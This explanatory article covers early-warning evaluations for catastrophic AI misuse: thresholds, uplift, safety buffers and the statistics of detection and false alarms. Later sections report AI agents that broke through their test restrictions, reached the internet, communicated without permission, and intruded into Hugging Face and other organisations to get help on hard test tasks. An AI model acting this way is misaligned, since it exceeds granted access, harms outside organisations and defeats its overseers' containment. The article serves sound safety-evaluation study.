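# Early-warning evaluations for catastrophic misuse of AI

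## What is an early-warning evaluation?

An early-warning evaluation is a test designed to show when an artificial intelligence (AI) model is nearing a dangerous level of ability. The danger is catastrophic misuse, in which people use a model to help carry out an attack that kills thousands or does comparable damage. Companies that build the most advanced models run these tests so that protections can be ready by the time a model reaches that level.

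Developers need these tests because they do not choose a model's abilities one by one. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns from enormous quantities of data, and its developers discover many of its abilities afterwards. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that a developer could produce a model skilled in weapons design or cyberattack without seeking those skills. The paper considered harms on the scale of tens of thousands of lives lost or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a lower figure of thousands of deaths in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), and counted only damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it.

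### The basic terms

The weapons at issue go by the abbreviation CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Developers usually treat cyberattacks as a separate category beside them.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause a given harm, how, and where an AI model would help.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that only repeats information available in any library gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. Experts and states start with many rungs, while novices have few. AI can add some of the missing rungs by supplying information or troubleshooting failures, but it cannot supply materials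 or a laboratory. The same model can therefore bring one attacker close to being able to cause a catastrophe while another remains far from it.

The size of the uplift also depends on which tools people are assumed to have already. In 2023, Anthropic measured uplift against search engines and textbooks, and deliberately excluded other companies' language models. If every developer could point to its rivals' models, each could argue that its own added little while the total risk kept rising. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a comparison with rivals at a later step, when reviewers deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable may consider what other public models can already do.

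A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model without added safeguards could contribute substantially to severe harm. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, OpenAI has two tiers named High and Critical, and Anthropic in 2023 tied its thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels. Uplift varies with the user, so a threshold often specifies a kind of user. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had one biological threshold for models that significantly help non-experts with known threats and another for models that help experts develop new ones.

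A safeguard is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. Some safeguards restrict how people use a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and watching for suspicious accounts. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone would need to run a copy.

### From a threat model to a response

Suppose a small group without scientific training wants to build a weapon. Analysts break the project into stages and conclude that the group could complete most of them with public information but would get stuck at one, where problems arise that normally take an expert to solve. This analysis is the threat model. The AI developer then defines its capability threshold as the ability to diagnose those problems reliably enough to get a novice through that stage.

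Next the developer needs a test that stands in for the real activity without teaching anybody to make a weapon. Specialists might write troubleshooting questions about harmless laboratory work that requires the same skill. The developer then sets an alarm threshold somewhat below the score it would expect of a dangerous model. It also decides in advance what to do if a model reaches that threshold, such as studying the model more closely, tightening security or delaying a release.

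In 2023, Anthropic planned to study weapons risks by first identifying threat models with outside experts, then defining which improvements in ability would raise the risk unacceptably, and finally looking for measurable signs that a model provides such an ability "or will provide this capability upon further scaling". Google similarly starts from the main paths to harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause that harm. In Google's 2024 document, a model that "passes" an early-warning evaluation has triggered the warning, which can confuse newcomers.

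An alarm is only the start of an investigation. Anthropic's 2023 policy required staff to pause training if stronger protections were not ready, and to find out whether the model was close to the threshold or the test had been too cautious. Google's current rules let staff reset the alarm if they find the model is still far from the threshold.

Errors early in this process carry through to the end, since a good score means little if the test is based on the wrong account of how an attack would happen. Anthropic conceded that experts disagreed about "every layer", from the choice of threat models to the tests themselves. Some companies have published very little about the first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for its use and publication of risk models because its framework mentioned "uplift" over internet search but never set out the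 causal steps by which a model would provide it.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

An early-warning evaluation tests whether a model is able to do something dangerous. Other evaluations test whether the model tends to do it, or whether safeguards stop a user from getting it done.

Shevlane and colleagues distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure what a model could do if someone directed it towards harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether the model is inclined to act harmfully, against the wishes of its developer or user. Musheno points out that an obedient model may still help a malicious user do serious damage, and that a model may be too weak to do any damage even if it is disobedient.

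Red-teaming instead tests a model's safeguards. People act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model with all its protections switched on. Anthropic's 2023 policy required this before the company could deploy a model that had crossed the threshold, and distinguished it from the threshold test, which concerned the model's underlying knowledge.

Testers have good reason to look first at what a model is able to do, leaving aside whether it would refuse. Anthropic judged that further training costing less than 1% of the original could almost certainly remove a model's learned refusals, so a thief who copied the weights would soon have a version without them. A similar rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Testers therefore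 have to get past the model's refusals, because a model that declines every question about weapons will score zero however much it knows.

An ability test overstates the danger from a well-guarded model. A developer can use a high score to judge how strong the safeguards have to be, but needs red-teaming to find out whether they are that strong.

### Two kinds of warning

People use "early warning" for two situations that leave very different amounts of time to prepare.

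In one kind of early-warning evaluation, a developer finds that a model it has built but not yet released may be dangerous. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) bases that conclusion on internal tests from the preceding days and on expert assessments. The announcement gave the public early warning, but the possibly dangerous capability already existed inside the company, and OpenAI had to rely on whatever security protected the model's weights that week.

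An early warning can also mean that tests on today's model suggest the next one may be dangerous. Anthropic gave this kind of warning in 2023. It judged that its then-current model, Claude 2, did not appear to present a significant risk of catastrophe, but saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify". Google included the same idea in its 2024 definition, which said the alarm should flag that a model may reach a threshold before the next round of tests.

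An early-warning evaluation is meant to warn about future models, because such a warning gives lead time, the interval between the warning and the arrival of the dangerous ability. A warning about the next model is less certain than a test of a finished one because it is partly a forecast. Shevlane and colleagues cautioned that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so results from smaller models are a poor guide to them.

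### The stages of a model's life

How early a warning comes also depends on what the developer is about to do with the model. Shevlane and colleagues define deployment as making a model available for use. They describe it as gradual, with more people getting access as evidence of safety accumulates.

A model can pose a risk before it is deployed, while it is still in training and exists only on the developer's computers. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed "containment risks" that come from merely possessing a powerful model, such as theft of the weights or an escape by the model itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

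Internal use comes next, when employees use the model for practical work, often writing software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this internal deployment and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it is released to outside users. Companies differ on how much protection this stage needs. Anthropic's 2023 deployment rules covered use by its own staff, who might be malicious or have had their accounts taken over. Google's current rules require safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level only for external deployment.

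A limited release gives access to chosen outsiders. Google normally assesses a new frontier model against its thresholds before the first external deployment, but it may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. In a public release, anyone who accepts the terms can use the model through an app or an interface that connects other software to it. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can still monitor use, tighten filters or withdraw the model.

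Releasing the weights ends that control. Anyone can download the model, run it privately and train it further, and Google noted in 2024 that this may let people remove any safeguards. Copies also stay in circulation even if the developer changes its mind. Anthropic doubted in 2023 that a model above its threshold could pass red-teaming under these conditions.

Whether a test result comes early enough therefore depends on its purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deploying a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so a test shortly before release may be early enough. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A test run only at the end of training would be too late to prevent a breach of that requirement.

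### Where the term came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) appeared in May 2023, when few tests addressed catastrophic harms. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and policy institutes. The paper proposed that before a large training run, developers should examine weaker models for "early warning signs" and try to forecast the results of the planned run. They should then repeat the tests at intervals during training, and delay or pause training if results were worrying. The better-known phrase "early warning system" comes from the title of the accompanying blog post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023).

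Four months later Anthropic turned much of this into company policy, with regular tests for "warning signs" and a commitment to pause if its protections fell behind. In December OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan to track and forecast catastrophic risks. The next month, under that plan, it published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of uplift from a large language model (LLM). OpenAI presented the study as a possible "tripwire" for further testing.

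Google DeepMind made "early warning evaluations" a formal term in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". The term has survived three revisions of the framework, the latest in April 2026. Other companies have changed their policies more. Anthropic has rewritten its 2023 policy, most recently as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework too (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

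### Why autonomy appeared beside weapons

Besides weapons assistance, the early lists of dangerous abilities included a seemingly quite different one, a model's capacity to act on its own for long periods, earn money, rent computers and run further copies of itself. Shevlane and colleagues called this self-proliferation and listed it as one of nine dangerous abilities.

Google classified autonomy as a misuse risk in 2024. A model that helps people develop a weapon supplies knowledge, but people still have to do the work. An autonomous model could also do much of the work, in many kinds of harmful activity. It could acquire its own resources and expand an operation far beyond what its owner could pay for. Google added that such activity might be especially hard to contain if well-equipped criminals or states supported it.

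Anthropic also reasoned that, because developers' methods for steering models are imperfect, a model able to spread by itself might cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended one. The company set its first autonomy threshold at early signs of this ability. It thought a model at that level would be unlikely to survive for long in the real world or to defeat even simple security measures, which left time to prepare for a more capable successor.

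Developers have since reorganised these categories. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research topics, outside the main tracked risks. Google's 2026 framework no longer treats autonomy as a separate domain, but as something that contributes to several dangers. It covers models that might act against their developers' intentions in a separate part on misalignment and automated AI research.

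## Why not wait for evidence of harm from models in use?

Manufacturers learn a lot from products already in use. Carmakers recall vehicles after a part fails, and doctors report side effects that drug trials missed. An AI developer could likewise release a model, watch for harm, and add safeguards if harm occurs.

The case for an earlier warning rests on four premises, some firmer than others: developers cannot take back some releases, safeguards take months to build, an attacker may strike long after getting help, and a single catastrophe may be intolerable.

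### Can a developer take a model back?

A developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs only on the developer's own servers, but cannot recall weights once they are published or stolen. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, lists the reversibility of a release as one of the factors that affect when to test.

A developer can withdraw a hosted model but not the answers it has already given. If someone has learned from the model how to solve the problem that was holding up a weapons project, they will still know how after the model is withdrawn.

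Restricting access to a few customers reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't eliminate it. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, but outsiders still got in after a chain of breaches at other companies. A developer can cut off such intruders, but these gained access before any general release.

### How long do safeguards take?

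Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences, which its security team began in early April 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers onto security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their goals by early summer, so the work took two or three months even at a company willing to set other projects aside. It still left a gap, because Anthropic had paid too little attention to evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, and its models caused trouble there.

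Some safeguards are much quicker to build. After the trouble became known in July, Anthropic built a classifier within weeks, a program that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment. These examples concern security and monitoring inside a company, so filters against weapons questions may take more or less time.

If safeguards are slow to build, the developer can withdraw a hosted model until they are ready. The company would lose revenue and its customers would lose a useful tool, but nobody would be in danger if the developer noticed the problem in time and no comparable model was available elsewhere. However, OpenAI expects that many other companies' models, including freely downloadable ones, will soon match the cyber abilities of its own.

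### Harm that comes late or goes unseen

Someone who gets a model's help with a weapon today still has to obtain materials, find a laboratory and repeat the steps that fail. Musheno's analysis for CSIS, the Washington think tank, counts such physical barriers as a reason why AI has changed biology less than hacking. These barriers stop many would-be attackers and delay the few who persist, so a model could have given decisive help a year ago without any visible result. The argument from delay is weaker for cyberattacks, where damage can follow within hours.

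People may also fail to notice harm that has already happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest cases dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it went looking in late July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Computer systems usually keep logs of their activity, whereas a person learning laboratory skills from a chatbot may leave far less for an outsider to find.

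### What a quiet record can show

Suppose that no AI-assisted catastrophe happens for several years. How much reassurance should that give?

A simple model treats catastrophes as independent events that happen at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians look for the λ at which that probability falls to 5%:

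e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

| Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 events a year |
| 3 | 1 event a year |
| 10 | 0.3 events a year |
| 30 | 0.1 events a year |
| 300 | 0.01 events a year |

Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot exclude a rate of one a year. A rate of 1% a year would still be alarming for an event that kills thousands, and excluding it would take about 300 years without one. ChatGPT became available in November 2022. If the four years since then count as free of catastrophe, they exclude only rates above about 0.75 a year.

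The table gives upper bounds on the rate, not estimates, so it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely next year. Other evidence points to a much lower rate. Terrorist groups rarely manage to kill on this scale, and Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Three years without a catastrophe add very little to that evidence, because they would occur 97% of the time if the true rate were 1% a year and 100% of the time if it were zero.

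The calculation also sets the upper bound too low, because it assumes a constant rate while the models keep changing. If a new model overtakes the best one every six months, the record for any one model covers half a year, and the upper bound is six events a year. Adding up the years since 2022 gives a longer record, but most of it describes weaker models. The time needed to prepare an attack shortens the record further. If preparation takes two years, three years without an attack are evidence only about help that models gave in the first year, and the bound rises from one event a year to three.

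Developers could instead count events that are more common than catastrophes, such as foiled plots or suspicious requests. They would learn much faster this way, since even a few dozen cases give a usable estimate of how often people attempt misuse. But they would then have to work out how many of the attempts could have succeeded, and in which ones the model's help would have made the difference. That requires a threat model and a measurement of the model's ability, both of which an early-warning evaluation also needs.

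The fourth premise, that one event may be intolerable, is a value judgement, but it is widely shared when the event would kill thousands of people. The statistics matter because of this premise. An airline regulator can learn from a series of minor failures before a serious crash. But if the first clear evidence about a model is a catastrophe, safeguards will come too late to prevent it.

### Harm before release

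Testing a model shortly before public release can also be too late, because companies use their models internally first. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even internal use, notably as a coding assistant for AI researchers, might call for testing beforehand. The model chiefly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it.

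OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was training several research models in May and June. Many of the agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks, had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but they found ways to do both. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the company's cybersecurity tests.

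By July 8 the agents were in contact again. Over the following days they broke into outside systems, mainly Hugging Face's, to look for help with the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report described several signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

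OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The worst case exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. The three Claude models involved behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. The oldest carried on. Another correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation after all. The newest stopped, although Anthropic cautioned that three unplanned incidents are not a controlled comparison.

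Both companies paused work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. By August 31 it had resumed its evaluations and most of this training.

OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. In September another research model gained limited internet access through a configuration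 error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These incidents were failures of containment. No outsider used a model to attack anybody, and the companies had switched off or reduced some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI found in later tests that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether a malicious customer could cause a catastrophe with a public model, and none about whether a novice could build a weapon with one. They do show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer has decided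 whether to release it.

These incidents also give some support to learning from experience. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", and it added new tests as a result. OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot" and changed how it monitors research. Real events had exposed weaknesses that the companies' tests had missed, and the victims could survive the harm. Yet OpenAI also had real events to learn from in May and early July, and it restarted its tests after fixing the immediate fault. Its monitoring of the models' written reasoning did not cover those tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it had by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Waiting for evidence therefore requires monitoring the places where it could appear and recognising it when it does.

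### The evidence dilemma

AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report and published it in February 2026. According to One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma*, decision-makers cannot always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little has its own risks. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Bengio calls the gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge".

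The dilemma shows that delay is not a neutral choice, because a developer that waits is also taking a risk on incomplete evidence. It does not settle what developers should do, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out. Early-warning evaluations are an attempt to get better evidence sooner, before anyone has to choose between an unrestricted release and a burdensome restriction.

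Opponents of early action are right that a severe possible outcome cannot by itself justify a restriction, since almost any powerful technology could conceivably contribute to a disaster. The probability matters too. If an event that would kill 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and large precautions would be worthwhile. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death a century. Neither a few years without such an event nor a frightening story about one can show which estimate is closer to the truth.

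Restrictions also take useful tools away from people who need them. Musheno warns in the CSIS analysis against restricting cyber-capable AI too heavily, because defenders use the same abilities. In a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Delaying a model with these abilities would leave some flaws unpatched for longer.

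This objection is still valid, but it applies mainly to what a developer does after an alarm. Running a test restricts nobody, and preparing a safeguard costs much less than withholding a model for a year. Testing still has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The July incidents happened during tests of dangerous abilities, so a badly contained evaluation can itself cause harm.

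Another objection is that a new model's uplift, or marginal risk, may be small. If existing tools offer nearly the same help, withholding the model achieves little. Musheno treats the comparison with existing tools as the central question for any evaluation of dangerous abilities. A laboratory trial with 153 participants gives the objection some support, since AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of practical tasks.

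The objection is valid to a point, since any threshold that ignores marginal risk will restrict harmless models. But it is a poor reason to wait, because someone has to measure the added danger to know that it is small. Those measurements also go out of date, since a trial of mid-2025 models cannot establish how much danger a late-2026 model adds.

The strongest alternative to early testing is staged release, in which developers gradually widen access to a model. No laboratory test can anticipate everything that users will try. Shevlane and colleagues, who favour early tests, also wanted developers to keep evaluating models after release, since users may discover new applications or new ways of prompting them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that watching earlier models in use may reveal abilities and risks, and show how well safeguards work. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate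 on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter, president of the AI evaluation research organisation METR, said that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

A staged release works well for faults that are common, visible and reversible, because a few thousand users will run into them within weeks and the developer can then correct them. It works badly for rare attacks that take a long time to prepare, because developers choose the first users for their trustworthiness and are unlikely to include anyone who would misuse the model. Even if they did, a trial of a few months would probably end before that person had done anything others could see.

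## How far below the danger level should the alarm be set?

An alarm that goes off only when a model has become dangerous leaves no time to build safeguards. Developers therefore set an alert threshold at a lower level of ability and treat a model that reaches it as a warning. The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, the level at which a model becomes dangerous, is called the safety buffer.

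Developers test their models in rounds separated by a testing interval, which they can measure in months or by growth in training computation. If a model crosses the alert threshold the day after one round, nobody finds out until the next round has been run and interpreted. By then the model, or its successor, has already crossed part of the safety buffer. The developer has to finish its safeguards within the lead time, which is the time left before the dangerous ability arrives.

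The safety buffer is therefore large enough if

time to cross the buffer ≥ testing interval + time to run the tests + time to build safeguards

The buffer needed between the alarm and the danger level depends on how fast models improve, so the same buffer can be ample one year and too small the next, even if the tests stay the same.

### A worked timetable

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once its time horizon reaches 40 hours. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 40-hour horizon could often do a week's work on its own. The developer sets its alert threshold at 10 hours. Both thresholds are invented, and a real threat model would involve more than one number.

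Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the model needs eight months to cross the buffer. With a three-month testing interval and one month of testing, the worst case looks like this:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model passes 10 hours, just after a round of tests |
| 3 | The next round begins |
| 4 | Staff have the results and raise the alarm |
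| 8 | The model reaches 40 hours |

The lead time is four months, so a developer that needs three months to build its safeguards would have a month to spare. If the model had passed 10 hours just before a round of tests, the lead time would have been seven months, but a developer cannot plan on that timing.

Tests can also understate what a model can do, especially if testers put too little work into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. If the tests understate the time horizon by a factor of 1.5, they show 10 hours only when the true figure is 15. Growing from 10 hours to 15 takes log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 of a doubling, or about 2.3 months. The alarm comes that much later, which cuts the lead time from 4 months to about 1.7, too little to get the safeguards ready.

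Faster progress shortens the warning time even further. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of AI models has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The table applies both rates to the same example.

| Doubling time | Time to cross the buffer | Lead time with accurate tests | Lead time if tests understate ability by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
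| 196 days | 12.9 months | 8.9 months | 5.1 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 1.7 months |
| 89 days | 5.9 months | 1.9 months | about 4 days |

At the fastest rate of progress, almost no lead time is left. The testing interval and the month of testing take four months however fast models improve, so faster progress shortens the buffer and the lead time by the same number of months, and the lead time was already the shorter of the two.

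A developer can also work backwards from the danger level to find where the alarm should go:

alert threshold = D / (m × 2^(t/d))

Here D is the danger level, m is the factor by which the tests understate ability, t is the total time needed for waiting, testing and building safeguards, and d is the doubling time. If safeguards take three months, t is seven months. If m is 1.5, the alarm should be set at about 12.5 hours for a doubling time of 196 days, 8 hours for four months and 5 hours for 89 days. The original choice of 10 hours is low enough only for the 196-day doubling time.

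The developer can also gain a month and a half of warning in the worst case, at any rate of progress, by testing every six weeks instead of every three months. Halving the alert threshold adds the time capabilities take to double once, which is four months if progress is moderate but less than three if it is fast.

All of this assumes that ability grows smoothly. In practice, a developer's next, larger model may be far more capable than its last. If the old model had a time horizon of 9 hours and the new one has 45, no model falls inside the safety buffer, and the new model is already past the danger level when it is first tested. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the new model partway through training, which is one reason to schedule tests by the amount of computation used as well as by date.

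### What happens when tests miss things

Tests sometimes miss an ability altogether, which the timetable doesn't account for because it assumes that tests have a constant measurement error. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of the consequences of such misses.

The paper places all dangers on one scale, y, and orders the tests by the severity of the danger each can detect. The AI system has a true danger level, y_t, which nobody observes directly. Tests above that level reveal no dangerous ability, and tests below it may or may not reveal what the system can do. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test reveals a dangerous ability.

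How well the tests work at each point on the scale is given by a detection rate, r(y). Over a very short stretch of the scale, of length du, the chance that the tests detect the ability is r(u)du, and the chance that they miss it is 1 − r(u)du, which is nearly e^(−r(u)du). For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, the tests must have missed everything between ŷ and the true level. Multiplying the chances of all those misses together gives

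F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

F(ŷ) is the probability that the estimate is at or below ŷ. If the detection rate is a constant k, the formula becomes e^(−k(y_t − ŷ)). Suppose the threshold of concern is 5 and the system has reached 6. With a detection rate of 2, the chance that the estimate is still at or below the threshold is e^(−2), or 14%. With a rate of 0.5, it is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

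Bova and colleagues model the danger level on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5, and assume that the level rises by one unit per time step. They compare good and poor testing, first with a constant detection rate and then with a rate that drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. They do not state the good and poor rates in the text, but rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the results they report.

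| Testing | Detection rate up to level 6 | Detection rate above level 6 | Average lag when detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 2 | 2 | 0.5 steps | below 0.01% |
| Poor throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 1.5 steps | 8% |
| Good, then thin | 2 | 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| Poor, then thin | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.27 steps | 41% |

The lag is the time between when the system crosses the threshold and when the tests detect it. A miss is when the system reaches the top of the scale without the tests ever placing it above 5.

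The average lag in the last row is shorter than with poor testing throughout, even though the testing is worse, because the average counts only the crossings that evaluators detect. When testing thins out above level 6, many crossings that evaluators would have detected late are missed instead, so they drop out of the average. A short average lag is therefore not very reassuring unless the chance of a miss is reported with it.

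The paper also models the reverse pattern, with thin testing up to level 6 and better testing above it. Detection then comes about one step later than with constant testing, because the tests are weak just after the threshold. The developer also gets little warning that the threshold is near. At a detection rate of 0.1, the average estimate is only about 1 when the true level is 5. If evaluators instead place the threshold well above the point where testing thins out, the chance of a miss exceeds 80% even when the earlier tests are good.

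In every case, the estimate is too low on average, because the tests can miss an ability but never detect one that is absent. With a constant detection rate, the shortfall settles at 1/k, which is half a unit for good testing and two units for poor testing. The paper describes this bias as positive, but its formula subtracts the true level from the average estimate, so the bias is negative.

The formula also gives the size of the safety buffer needed. With a buffer of length b, the chance that the tests have raised the alarm by the time the system becomes dangerous is 1 − e^(−kb). For a 95% chance, b must be about 3/k, which is 1.5 units for good tests and 6 units for poor ones. The danger level is only 5 units above zero, so a buffer of 6 does not fit on the scale. With poor tests, even an alarm set just above zero would go off in time in only 92% of cases, so a lower alert threshold can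 make up for a weak test only up to a point. The buffer would have to be larger still to leave time for building safeguards.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any actual model. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and concluded that detection rates would be hard to infer from them. They also assume in their simulations that unchanged tests give the same results each time, so an ability the tests have missed stays hidden until somebody adds new tests. This assumption is too pessimistic if evaluators keep improving their methods.

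The paper recommends dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests of more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, their estimates keep falling further behind. If they test only around a distant threshold, they may see no upward trend and conclude that they have plenty of time. Commercial competition could also create false comfort. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back, so the estimates improve for a while before becoming badly wrong just past the threshold.

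### What false alarms and misses cost

Bova and colleagues' model excludes false alarms, so it gives no reason to avoid setting the alert threshold as low as possible. In practice, a low threshold will often trigger the alarm for AI systems that are far from dangerous.

A false alarm takes up staff time and may delay a useful model. It can also lead a developer to install safeguards that it does not yet need, such as filters that block legitimate questions from biology students. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if the company had to pause training and then found that its test had been too cautious, it could not resume training until it had built new evaluations and formally updated the policy with the board's approval.

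A missed warning can have far more serious consequences. Under the same policy, if a model passed the capability threshold during training, Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately and decide whether the danger justified deleting them. If the company found it had underestimated a model already in use, it had to stop offering that model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that the safety buffer would usually make full withdrawal unnecessary.

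A simple rule from decision theory weighs the two errors. Let p be the probability that the model is close to the danger level, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm is worthwhile if

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, or p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should raise the alarm whenever p exceeds 1%. Most of its alarms may then be false, which would not by itself mean the test is bad.

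Suppose a developer tests 100 models, of which 5 are inside the safety buffer. Its test flags 95% of those 5 and 20% of the other 95, which makes about 5 correct alarms and 19 false ones. The developer could follow each alarm with a second, more thorough test that flags 95% of models inside the buffer and 10% of the rest. If the two tests make independent errors, about 2 false alarms remain. However, the chance of missing a model inside the buffer rises from 5% to almost 10%, because the second test can clear a model that the first correctly flagged.

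Some developers test in stages. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a simple multiple-choice test first, with a more thorough evaluation only for models that did well on it. Google now uses lighter versions of its early-warning evaluations to check updated models between full assessments. Staging reduces the work each false alarm causes, so the developer can set a lower alert threshold at the first stage.

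Frequent false alarms also make people stop believing the alarms, an effect the decision rule leaves out. Bova and colleagues list "motivated reasoning" among the barriers to effective testing. Staff working to a tight deadline may dismiss a real warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. New tests designed to justify it can also distort later estimates.

Google's current framework lets staff reset an alarm that went off too early. Some such rule is necessary because an alarm that goes off for every new model is uninformative. But outsiders may not be able to tell an honest correction from a convenient excuse. Bova and colleagues suggest that, during a period of slow, steady progress, evaluators register new tests in advance, stating which results would confirm their current estimates and which would show them to be wrong. This would also make it harder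 to explain away an alarm afterwards.

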